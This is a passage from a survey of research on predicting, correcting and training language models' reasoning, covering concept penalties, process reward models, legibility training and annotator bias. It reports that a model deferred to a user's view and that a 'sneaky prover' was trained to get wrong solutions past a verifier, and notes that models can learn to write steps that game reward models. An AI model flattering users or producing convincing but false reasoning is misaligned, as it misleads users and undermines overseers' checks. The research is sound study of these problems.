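Predicting a model's answer to a new question is a different skill from predicting how editing its reasoning would affect its answer. In the earlier problem about pens, the model writes "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 7 = 29". A reader can infer that it multiplies and then subtracts, and correctly predict that it will answer 41 for 4 boxes. But the reader still can't tell whether changing 36 to 46 in the text would change the answer.

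Predicting the answer for 4 boxes requires knowing the model's rule, while predicting the effect of the edit requires knowing how the model uses what it has written. In a concept bottleneck model with a simple formula, the two are the same, because the weights show what the model will do with any set of scores.

The evidence does not clearly show that people are good at predicting answers but bad at predicting edits. In the first study by Hong and Roth, explanations raised volunteers' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 5% of the possible improvement. Levy and colleagues' participants also covered about 5% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score. The comparison is rough because Hong and Roth's baseline is people's accuracy without an explanation, while Levy and colleagues' is chance. Most of the encouraging results for predicting answers come from studies where language models, not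 people, made the predictions.

Someone who can predict a model's answers may know when to distrust it, but to correct it through its reasoning, they also need to know which step to change and what the change will do.

### A direct test

Researchers could compare the two skills by testing both in the same people, using the same chains of thought. The problems should vary in difficulty and include many that the model gets wrong. Participants would first predict the model's answers to related questions. They would then choose a step in the original reasoning to correct, rewrite it, and write down the answer they expect. They would also rewrite a step that a program picked at random.

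The model would continue 50 times each from the original and the two edited versions. Suppose it reaches the right answer in 10% of attempts from the original, 25% after the edit to the random step, and 60% after the edit to the step the participant chose. Editing the chosen step would then have raised accuracy by 35 percentage points more than editing the random one. Researchers would also compare the answer each participant expected with the model's most common answer, since an edit can help for reasons the participant didn't foresee.

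A second group would see the question and the wrong answer but not the reasoning, and write a hint to add to the prompt. If their hints worked as well as the first group's edits, reading the reasoning would not have helped people correct the model, even if it had helped them predict its answers.

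## Can a model be trained to reason as people expect?

People can learn to predict a model by studying it, but developers can also train the model to be easier to predict. They can penalise it for relying on features that a person considers irrelevant, reward it for good reasoning steps, or keep an update from invalidating what users have learned about the old version. They can also train its explanations to be easier to check or more useful for predicting its answers.

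### Penalising the wrong reasons

The fruit packer's AI might reject apples photographed under a yellow lamp because most of the bruised apples in its training photographs were under that lamp. This pattern makes the AI more accurate on those photographs, so further training on them will not remove it. The packer knows the lamp has nothing to do with bruises, but she can't express this by labelling apples as "bruised" or "not bruised".

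Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add this kind of knowledge to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

L = −Σ y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ θ_i²

The first term penalises wrong answers. Here, y_nk is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives to that class. The last term is a standard precaution that keeps the model's weights, θ, small.

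The middle term is new. A_nd is 1 if a person has marked feature d of example n (a pixel, for instance) as irrelevant, and 0 if not. The derivative measures how much the model's log probabilities would change if that feature changed slightly. If the packer marks the background pixels, the model can reduce its loss by making its decisions less sensitive to the background. Pixels she hasn't marked add nothing to this term.

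Ross and colleagues penalised sensitivity to irrelevant features instead of rewarding sensitivity to relevant ones. When a model's confidence is high, a slight change to a relevant pixel should make little difference to its answer, so low sensitivity to relevant features is not a fault in that case.

They tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated the digit, while in the test images it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. Penalising the network for relying on the squares raised test accuracy to about 96%, which matched its accuracy on images without them.

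People may need to mark only some of the images. On a set of simple coloured images that either of two rules could classify, marking about 1,000 images (5% of the data) made the network switch rules. Fifty marked images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

If nobody knows which features are irrelevant, developers can train a series of models, penalising each new one for relying on the features that earlier ones used. An expert then chooses between the models. On the digits, the second model ignored the squares, but some later models used them again.

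The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is hard to set. If it is far too high, the model ignores the labels and does no better than guessing. Developers would normally choose the value that gives the best accuracy on held-out data, but held-out data with the same grey squares would favour a model that uses them. Ross and colleagues recommend making the first two terms roughly equal in size. The method also needs features that a person can point to, and the tone of an essay is much harder to mark than a corner of an image.

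### Correcting explanations in a loop

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) made the process interactive. The model selects an example, predicts its label and shows which parts of the input it relied on. A person corrects the label or marks the parts that should not matter, and the model trains again.

Training can use the person's marks through a version of Ross and colleagues' penalty, applied to a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. It can also use them to make counterexamples, which are copies of the image with the same label but with the marked part randomised. On pictures of clothing with misleading squares, adding one counterexample per training image raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%. Adding three raised it to 85%, the same as with the penalty. The marks came from a simulated user who never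 missed an irrelevant part.

A more realistic task was to detect a fungal disease in discs cut from sugar beet leaves. A network that used images taken at many wavelengths, including some invisible to people, was 99% accurate. But for infected leaves it relied mainly on the agar, the gel on which the discs lay. A plant physiologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a diagnosis, so the researchers penalised the network for using anything outside the leaf. It then focused on the diseased spots, and its accuracy fell to 95%.

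The correction would probably lower accuracy by less than four points in a beet field, where there is no agar to help the original network. To estimate how the networks would do without that clue, Schramowski and colleagues replaced the background of the test images with an average colour. When they averaged over whole training images, the original network scored 50%, no better than guessing, and the corrected one scored 82%. When they averaged over backgrounds only, the scores were 81% and 87%. The corrected network did better both times, but how much better depended on how they removed the clue.

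The method failed on ordinary colour photographs of the same leaves. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and no setting of the penalty made the network ignore the background completely. The corrected version of the first network relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible range, which these photographs didn't record. Penalising a network for using the background doesn't help much if the image contains too little information about the leaf.

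### Rewarding each step

With language models, developers can judge reasoning steps instead of parts of an image. A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Developers can use the scores to choose among several solutions or as a reward in training.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues collected over a million human labels for steps in mathematical solutions. They kept about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions and published them as PRM800K. To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. Most of the solutions were wrong. According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), the researchers chose the wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highest, because the model could learn the most from them.

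A process reward model learns to predict these labels. For each step t, training reduces

−log p(label of step t | problem, steps 1 to t)

Suppose a model answers the earlier problem about pens by writing "3 × 12 = 46" and then "46 − 7 = 39". Checking the final answer shows only that 39 is wrong, but labelling each step shows that the error is in the multiplication. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) summarises the early research as showing that models trained on step labels were more reliable judges than those trained only on outcomes.

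However, the second step shows why steps can be hard to label. The subtraction is correct, but it starts from a wrong number, and labellers need a rule for such cases. Judging whether a step is useful is harder still. *PRO-Step* (2026) reports an audit of machine-written labels for a system that searches for documents and reasons about them. It measures agreement with κ, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The value was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the question was whether a passage added useful new information. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, so the last figure is rough. (Labels can also carry the labellers' own biases.)

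Human labels are expensive too, especially when the work requires experts. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a cheaper method used in an earlier system, Math-Shepherd. A program stops a solution after a given step, has a model finish it several times, and scores the step by the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If six of eight continuations of the pen problem end in 29, the step scores 0.75. *ScalePRM* (2025) aims to produce step labels without human labellers or known answers, and *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

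A score based on continuations measures whether a step leads to right answers, not whether a person would expect the step or even consider it correct. Many of the false steps that von Recum and colleagues inserted would have scored highly, because the models usually recovered from them.

Developers also train reasoning models with rewards that depend only on the final answer, which a program can check. This avoids a weakness of process reward models, where the model in training can learn to write steps that score well without being good. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes programmed checks for individual steps as well. But a reward for the answer alone gives the model no incentive to reach it in a way people would expect.

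### Updates that keep users' knowledge useful

Even a model that people have learned to predict can surprise them after an update. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, measure this risk with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both models get right / cases that the old model gets right

Suppose a doctor's AI gives the right advice for 950 out of 1,000 patients. All 50 errors involve patients under 65, so she has learned to accept its advice on older patients and decide the younger cases herself. The developer then installs a new AI that gives the right advice for 980 patients, but all 20 of its errors involve older patients. Accuracy has risen from 95% to 98%, but because the doctor still accepts the AI's advice on older patients, she now accepts 20 wrong recommendations instead of none.

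The compatibility score is high, at 930/950 or 0.98, but it counts all patients equally, regardless of which recommendations the doctor trusts. If the 20 new errors had concerned younger patients whom the old AI got right, she would have accepted none of them, yet the score would have been the same. Bansal and colleagues also define a stricter condition, which requires the new model to be right wherever the user trusts the AI and the old model was right. This would detect the problem, but a developer with thousands of users can't easily find out when each of them trusts the AI.

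To train for compatibility, they add a term to the usual loss, L:

L_c = L + λ_c × D

D equals L for cases that the old model got right and 0 for others. So if λ_c is 2, the loss on a case the old model got right counts three times as much as the same loss on a case it got wrong.

A workshop paper on the same work, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describes a test with the production-line game. After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Players did better if the update only removed errors, but if it introduced errors in new places, they did worse than they would have with the old Marvin, because they had to relearn when to overrule it. Their performance later stabilised, so some of the harm may be temporary, though a doctor may not get feedback as quickly as a player does.

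Ordinary training didn't produce compatible updates. The researchers trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. Compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst case, the AUROC for predicting deaths rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the new model was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one had got right. Most real updates probably involve a smaller change than this 25-fold increase in data.

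Adding D improved compatibility, at first with little loss of performance. Very high compatibility reduced performance much more, so the method can't guarantee that users won't have to relearn anything. It also preserves only users' knowledge of when the AI is right. The new model may reach the same answers for entirely different reasons.

### Training explanations to predict behaviour

Counterfactual simulatability can be a training goal as well as a test. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model for reasoning that helps a second model, the simulator, predict its answer to a changed question. With hints, the method works like this:

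1. The model answers a question that includes a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and the same question without the hint.
2. The simulator reads the hinted question, the model's reasoning and its answer, then predicts the model's answer without the hint.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning, for example to state that the hint influenced it. It has ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
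4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely.

Apart from a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite, the loss is

loss = −R log p(good) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(bad))

Here p(good) and p(bad) are the probabilities that the model writes the successful and unsuccessful reasoning, each with its answer. R is a weight that depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone.

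In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, GPT-OSS 120B answered "no" and presented this as a moral judgement. After training, it wrote that it would normally say "yes" but "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and again answered "no". The model still deferred to the user, but a reader could now see what it would have said otherwise. Hase and Potts intended this, since their reward doesn't discourage the model from relying on hints.

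On one set of logic questions, when a hint had changed the model's answer, the simulator detected this 12% of the time before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases. Across their experiments, Hase and Potts report a gain of about 35 points on a score that rewards detection and penalizes false alarms. The model also improved on kinds of hints it had not seen in training, so it had learned more than a few stock phrases for admitting that it used a hint.

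The gain was only about 2 points for more general changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least". On two of the four datasets, even this gain came from changes in the model's answers and not from better reasoning text. Training on hints didn't help with these general changes, and it helped little with hints that an option was wrong. For another model, the combined score rose from 34% to 72% with hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% with hints against one. Training usually lowered accuracy by 1 or 2 points, which Hase and Potts think developers could avoid by also rewarding correct answers.

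A useful further test for steering would be to delete the sentence about adjusting the response and see whether the answer about the doughnut becomes "yes". If it doesn't, the sentence accurately describes the user's influence, but she can't remove that influence by deleting the sentence.

### Training solutions to be easy to check

A person who can't predict an answer may still be able to check it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call reasoning legible if it is clear and easy to check. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. The model became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training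 went on.

Kirchner and colleagues then set up a game between a small verifier model and a much larger prover model. The verifier learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover has a helpful role, in which it tries to convince the verifier with correct solutions, and a sneaky role, in which it tries to do so with incorrect ones. In each round, a new verifier trains on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, and then the prover trains again.

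In the version that worked best, V′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem:

- If V′ is positive and the solution suits the role, the reward is V′.
- If V′ is positive but the solution doesn't suit the role, the reward is −V′.
- If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1.

For example, the helpful prover gets a reward of 0.6 for a correct solution with a V′ of 0.6, and −0.6 for an incorrect one with the same V′. It gets −1 for a correct solution that the verifier scores as less convincing than average. So an unclear correct solution can get a lower reward than a clear incorrect one.

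By the end of training, people could check the helpful prover's solutions as easily as the original model's, and the solutions were correct much more often. But the helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

Training with a small verifier therefore helped people as well, which surprised the researchers. The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to detect, although this finding comes from a pilot study with acknowledged flaws. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the prover left the solutions hard to read. The experiments covered only school mathematics with known answers, so it is uncertain how much accuracy would be lost on a legal argument or a long computer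 program.

Legible reasoning also need not be faithful, since a student can guess an answer and then write a flawless proof of it.

### Do models learn best from reasoning that people like?

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compares the reasoning that helps models with the reasoning that people find clear. The researchers trained four small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on questions about which events in a passage happened at the same time. Each model learned from one of four kinds of reasoning: DeepSeek-R1's own chains of thought, summaries of those chains, explanations written afterwards, or short correct steps generated by a program.

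R1's chains produced the highest accuracy in all four models except Qwen3-8B, and the programmed steps were among the least effective. People had nearly the opposite preference. Each of four groups of 25 people rated one kind of reasoning. R1's chains scored about 3.4 out of 5 for qualities such as being predictable and easy to follow, while the programmed steps scored 4.6 to 4.9. R1's chains were also rated much more mentally demanding, at 4.65 compared with 2.31 for the programmed steps.

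Length could explain much of both results. R1's chains are long, whereas the summaries had to be under 100 words and the programmed steps mostly picked out the relevant facts. A longer text gives a model more to learn from but takes people longer to read. A fairer comparison would match the texts for length. The study also used only one kind of question, and its participants rated how predictable the reasoning felt without having to predict anything. Such impressions can be a poor guide to how well people can predict a model, as Chen and colleagues found with plausible explanations.

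Other results suggest that the conflict isn't always this strong. Hase and Potts's rewriting made GPT-OSS 120B's reasoning much more informative about hints, while its average length fell slightly, from 137 words to 133. When they instead rewarded the model's own attempts without rewriting them, the average grew to 187 words, and the model did worse on new kinds of hint.

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use chains of thought only to improve performance, and should produce separate explanations for users. Kirchner and colleagues similarly suggest separating a model's chain of thought from its proof that the answer is correct. Separating them could avoid the legibility tax but would make steering harder. If the model writes an explanation after deciding, editing that explanation can't affect the decision unless the model starts again.

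Using one text for both purposes also has a risk, because rewarding reasoning that looks acceptable can change the text without changing the model's behaviour.

### Should models reason like people?

The best argument for constraining a model is that people sometimes know things the data can't show. Ross and colleagues describe a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to return to hospital. It learned that asthma lowered the risk, because patients with asthma had received better care. In fact, asthma put them in greater danger, and a hospital that gave them less care based on the model's predictions could have killed some of them. More data from the same hospital would have reinforced the mistake, but a doctor could have recognised it immediately.

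Human knowledge can also reduce the amount of data a model needs. On the simple coloured images, Ross and colleagues marked every pixel as irrelevant except those that one rule used. The network then reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, instead of almost 10,000. People also care about a model's reasons. When Schramowski and colleagues surveyed 106 people, participants lost trust in a model whose explanations showed the wrong rule, even when its answers were right.

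The main argument against training a model to reason as people expect is that people may not know the right reasons. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that even scientific experts may not know them. They also point to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and discovered strategies outside the human tradition. Penalising it for departing from expert play might have prevented it from finding those strategies.

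AlphaZero's developers could let it play strangely because every game ended in a clear result. The hospital had no such check, since its records reflected the care patients received as well as how ill they were. Constraints on a model's reasons are therefore most useful when its results are slow, ambiguous or distorted in this way. People have much less reason to insist that a model think like them when they can check its results reliably and under the conditions in which they will use it.

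Penalising one known shortcut is also much safer than prescribing a whole way of reasoning. The physiologist could rule out the agar as a sign of leaf disease without knowing every real sign. After her correction, the network could still recognise infected leaves that had no visible spots. It might have lost that ability if she had restricted it to the spots she could see.

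## What errors and biases do people bring to correcting a model?

Users who edited an AI agent's plans sometimes made them worse, although the physiologist who ruled out the agar was right. Many experiments on correction avoid this problem by taking corrections from a dataset or from a simulated expert who is never wrong. Real annotators can get tired, misread the task or disagree with one another. Annotator bias is a systematic pattern in labels or corrections that comes from the annotators rather than the task.

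### One correction from start to finish

Suppose a model labels social media posts by the writer's view of the government's measures against Covid-19. One post is "Great, another lockdown." The model writes "The writer calls the lockdown great, so they support it" and gives the label "support". An annotator then checks its work:

1. She sees the output. Because she reads "support" before forming a view of her own, she may only ask herself whether "support" could fit. This is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.
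2. She decides whether it is wrong. The post may be sarcastic, but she would have to read the writer's other posts to find out, and accepting the label takes one click. Avoiding effort favours the model's answer.
3. She locates the error. To say what is wrong with the reasoning, she has to decide what the writer meant. If she dislikes lockdowns herself, she may hear criticism in "Great", while a colleague who supports them may hear a harmless joke.
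4. She writes a replacement. She has written "The writer criticises the measure" for the last 20 posts, so she writes it again, although this writer may just be weary. Familiar wording has replaced a more accurate description.
5. She moves on. Nobody tells her whether she was right, so she may well treat the next sarcastic post in the same way.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) draws on older research about people who check how others have coded survey answers. According to that research, checkers save effort, rely on rules of thumb, let liking or familiarity override their reasoning, and expect a system to be logical even where its errors are random.

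### How strongly do suggestions anchor people?

Measuring anchoring requires a comparison group that sees no suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people read excerpts from community conversations, mostly about Covid-19 vaccination in New York, and choose the themes that applied. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

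Without suggestions, the majority of annotators chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. When they could see GPT-4's choices, they chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. The theme "basing decisions on data" was assigned to 19 of the 200 excerpts, up from 4. Suggestions also made annotators more confident, but no faster. Annotators failed simple comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without, so they had not stopped paying attention altogether.

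Showing people GPT-4's suggestions changed their labels in a way that raised GPT-4's measured performance. Its F1 score, which is 1 for perfect labelling, was 0.47 when Schroeder and colleagues graded it against people who had worked alone, and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions. The experiment can't show that the new labels were worse, because the themes were open to interpretation. High agreement between annotators who have seen the same suggestions is also weak evidence of quality, because they may all have agreed with the same suggestion.

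### When a correction takes extra work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested whether people correct less when correcting takes more effort. Each of 2,784 online workers checked ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control which were wrong.

They varied three things at random. Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. The first three figures were either all right or all wrong. Half the participants could also win a bonus of £0.75 by finishing in the most accurate 10%. The results cover only the last seven figures, of which four were wrong and three were right:

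under-correction = wrong figures accepted / all wrong figures

over-correction = right figures rejected / all right figures

Someone who accepts one of the four wrong figures and rejects one of the three right ones has an under-correction rate of 25% and an over-correction rate of 33%. Their accuracy is 5/7, or 71%.

Participants who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections and missed more errors. Yet their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%) because they also rejected fewer figures that were right. The extra work seems to have discouraged both good and bad corrections. When the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics, the difference in accuracy disappeared, but the drop in corrections remained. They suggest having one group judge the figures and another supply the replacements, so that nobody saves work by accepting an error.

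The bonus made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small, or people may already have been doing their best. It also did not matter whether the first three figures were right or wrong, so a brief first impression of the AI did not carry over.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week or more earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Sceptics caught more errors than those with favourable views and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics might explain the difference.

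The sceptics' advantage may also depend on how often the AI is wrong. In this test, it was wrong on four of the seven figures. Suppose a sceptic misses 30% of wrong figures and rejects 30% of right ones, while an enthusiast misses 45% and rejects 15%. The sceptic would then score 70% on the test and the enthusiast 68%. If only one figure in ten were wrong, the sceptic would still score 70%, but the enthusiast would score 82%.

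Accuracy varied far more with the kind of error than with any of the experimental changes:

| Figure shown to participants | Judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrong because of a slip such as swapped digits | 82% |
| Wrong because it came from another year or category | about 77% |
| Wrong under the task's rules on what counts | 31% |
| Right, but only specialist knowledge would confirm it | 21% |

More effort might help people notice swapped digits, but it would help someone who doesn't understand the rules much less. The participants had only a short tutorial, and experts might have done better on the last two rows.

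### Suggestions that adapt to the annotator

Good suggestions can help people who lack expertise. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, divided 21 students into three groups of seven. The students labelled tweets as supporting a government measure, opposing it, commenting neutrally, or unrelated. One group saw no suggestions. Another saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 tweets that experts had labelled. The third saw the same model's suggestions at first, but in the second round each student had a personal model that was also trained on that student's own labels.

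| | Matched the experts' label | Agreement between students (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 71% | 0.48 |
| Fixed suggestions | 91% | 0.78 |
| Suggestions that adapt | 83% | 0.65 |

These scores make the suggestions look more helpful than they would normally be. The test tweets were among the 200 the model had learned from, and at least 94% of its suggestions on them were right, compared with only 68% on tweets it had not seen. The students accepted roughly 70% of suggestions in both rounds, so they were not approving everything, and their trust did not grow over time. But the acceptance rate doesn't show whether the suggestions they rejected were wrong.

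Adaptation does not explain why the third group did worse than the second. The third group was already behind in the first round, at 84% versus 90%, when both groups had the same model. Its average acceptance rate stayed about the same after the suggestions began to adapt. Individual students differed, however. One accepted fewer suggestions as the model changed, while another, whose model had changed relatively little, accepted the most. Beck, Lee and colleagues conclude that adaptation does not generally amplify bias but can affect individuals differently. With so few students, a moderate general effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

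Adapting a model to one person can reinforce that person's consistent mistakes. If the annotator in the lockdown example always labels sarcastic posts as "support", her personal model will learn to suggest that label for them. She may then treat its suggestions as independent confirmation, even though it learned the mistake from her.

### Detecting shortcuts

The researchers removed one of the 21 students, who had averaged less than a second per tweet and accepted almost every suggestion. Every other student averaged at least seven seconds, so this shortcut was easier to spot than most.

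Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, looked for them in a writing task, which is closer to writing a replacement than to choosing a label. They asked 73 online workers to write difficult multiple-choice questions about short Wikipedia passages, and recorded their keystrokes and the time they took. The researchers then computed six signs of low effort for each person:

- spending little time
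- writing little
- listing the correct answer first, before inventing the wrong ones
- taking the answer from the first or last sentence of the passage
- reusing the same wording from one question to the next
- copying wording from the passage

Any of these signs can have an innocent explanation on a single question, since a fast worker may just be good at the job. Malaviya and colleagues therefore averaged each sign over all of a person's questions. They gave 49 of the workers cognitive reflection tests, whose questions tempt people into a quick wrong answer. The signs of low effort correlated moderately with worse scores, which suggests that the signs measure a tendency to take shortcuts.

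The researchers took the top quarter of workers on each of six signs of taking shortcuts. 68% of workers were in at least one top quarter, and 14% were in at least four. A top quarter exists however careful everyone is, so the 68% is not the share of workers who cut corners to a harmful degree. If the signs were unrelated, about 82% of workers would be in at least one top quarter and only 4% in at least four. Shortcuts therefore seem to cluster in the same people, although some of the signs may overlap for other reasons. Neither passage length nor the number of questions a worker had already written predicted shortcuts, so tiredness is not an obvious explanation.

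### Mistakes, shortcuts and differences of judgment

People use "bias" to mean at least three things that call for different remedies. A mistake is a wrong answer from someone who was trying to get it right, such as a participant who misunderstood the rules on emissions. Better instructions or a more expert annotator may prevent it. A shortcut is a way to save effort, such as accepting a label without reading the post. It sometimes gives the right answer, so checking accuracy alone may not reveal it. A defensible difference of judgment is a disagreement in which each person has good reasons, and more training or effort may not remove it.

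In *Blind Spots and Biases*, Gautam and Srinath (2024) worry more about consistent disagreement among careful, well-informed annotators than about carelessness. One of their examples is "social media", which a grammarian can reasonably analyse as an adjective and a noun or as two nouns. Another is annotators who mistake harmless banter for hate speech because they don't know how the speakers usually talk to each other. The second case is closer to a mistake than to a difference of judgment, since someone who knows the speakers could explain what they meant.

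A majority vote treats disagreements alike, whatever their cause. If three annotators read "Great, another lockdown" as criticism and two read it as a joke, the vote records criticism and discards the disagreement. It would do the same if the two had clicked the wrong button. Asking annotators for their reasons helps distinguish a different reading from a mistake.

Another approach is to fix the instructions first and see which disagreements remain. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a project that used about 50 trial examples to find gaps in its guidelines before five people independently labelled each item. All five chose different labels for only about 1% of items, which the researchers take as evidence that the remaining disagreements came from borderline cases rather than unclear rules. This is rather weak evidence, because five people choosing at random from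 five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time.

### Why reasoning steps are harder to correct

Annotators can agree almost perfectly about errors in reasoning if the reasoning is simple enough. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues had at least three people look for the first error in a model's reasoning on tasks such as alphabetizing words. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was at least 0.979 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators needed no expertise, and the researchers had chosen tasks in which mistakes would be unambiguous.

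Harder problems give very different results. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in which six people checked 18 model-written solutions to difficult physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They named the same step as the first error only 43% of the time, or 64% if neighbouring steps counted as a match. Most people could tell that something was wrong, but correcting a solution also requires locating the error.

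Annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning. If a model tries conservation of energy and then drops it because it doesn't help, one annotator may see an error and another a sensible attempt. Yeadon and colleagues settled this by counting any false claim made along the way as an error, but not the abandoned approach itself.

Judging each step also gives annotators more chances to disagree. If two people agree on 95% of steps, they will disagree about at least one step in 23% of five-step solutions. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) reports disagreement about the soundness of at least one step in 22.9% of responses, but about the correctness of the answer in only 0.3%. Longer records may also lower agreement about agents' errors. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), agreement on an agent's critical error was 0.91 on one set of tasks and 0.674 on another that had longer records and more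 code.

A step can also contain a factual error but follow logically. In an example from *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024), a model gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion follows from it. The researchers found that checking facts and checking logic can interfere with each other, so they made them separate tasks. Even then, agreement among five annotators was only 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for logic. In 18% of the answers, at least one step had no label that three of the five agreed on.

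Steps that build on an earlier error are hard to judge, so many projects ask annotators to find only the first error. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for science and logic problems. When its three annotators disagreed, they read one another's reasons and could change their minds, for up to two rounds. The paper reports full agreement on 76.4% of the final examples, although its figures for the nine subjects average about 81%. Both figures exclude the roughly 15% of examples that the researchers discarded, many because no two annotators agreed. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it can also lead people to adopt a confident colleague's view.

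Some researchers also use suggestions to save time on this work. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), trained annotators reviewed pre-filled labels for each reasoning step and corrected them where necessary. This let them concentrate on the difficult steps, but anchoring is also hardest to detect in those steps, because there may be no agreed answer to compare the labels with.

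All of these studies measure agreement on whether a step is wrong or where the error lies, not on what should replace it. People can also disagree about the replacement. If a model writes "3 × 12 = 46", almost everyone will change 46 to 36. If it writes "The writer calls the lockdown great, so they support it", one person may write "The writer is being sarcastic", another may write "The writer's view is unclear", and a third may delete the sentence. All three corrections could be reasonable, and each could lead the model to a different label. Even a replacement that everyone accepts may not change the answer, since people are poor at telling which steps influence what the model writes next.

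## Do annotators' biases reach the model's behaviour?

When someone corrects a model during use, the correction normally affects only one answer. Suppose a model reads "Great, another lockdown" as support for the measure, and an annotator who dislikes lockdowns rewrites the step as "The writer is being sarcastic". The label for that post changes, but the model's weights stay the same, so it will read the next post just as it would have before. (Systems that store corrections and reuse them are an exception.)

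Training on corrections changes the model's weights. After a few hundred corrections like this one, the model may call "Great, the trains are running again" sarcastic, even though nobody corrected a post about trains. An annotator's bias has transferred if it appears in the model's answers to items that no annotator has worked on.

### A test for transfer

A model that sees too much sarcasm may have picked up the habit somewhere other than its annotators. To find out whether the annotators are responsible, researchers could compare two groups of them:

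1. A starting model labels 2,000 posts and writes its reasoning for each.
2. Group A, whose members opposed lockdowns, corrects all 2,000. Group B, whose members supported them, corrects the same 2,000 separately.
3. The researchers train one copy of the model on each group's corrections, with the same settings, and repeat this several times because training involves some randomness.
4. Both copies label 1,000 new posts that neither group has seen.

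Suppose the results for ambiguous posts are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Posts labelled as criticism | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| By the annotators, on the original posts | 70% | 40% |
| By the model they trained, on new posts | 53% | 41% |

The annotators differ by 30 percentage points and the models by 12, so about 40% of the difference transferred. To check whether this is due to chance, the researchers could split Group A at random and train a model on each half's corrections to all the posts. If those two models differ by only 3 points, most of the 12-point gap probably comes from the difference between the groups.

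The gap doesn't show which group is right. To find out, the researchers could ask the people who wrote the posts what they meant. If the writers meant 43% of the new posts as criticism, Group A's model overestimates the share by 10 percentage points and Group B's underestimates it by 2.

The researchers could also train a second pair of models on the corrected labels without the corrected reasoning. If those models differ by 8 points instead of 12, the reasoning added 4 points to the transfer.

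No published study appears to test whether annotators pass on their biases when they correct a model's reasoning steps. The existing evidence comes from ratings, questions that annotators wrote, and words they marked as reasons, so any conclusion about corrected steps is an inference. Corrected steps could plausibly transmit more bias than labels, because a step such as "The writer is being sarcastic" gives the model a reason it can apply to other texts. They could also transmit less, if the model learns to write the annotator's sentence without basing its answer on it.

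### Models trained on different groups' ratings

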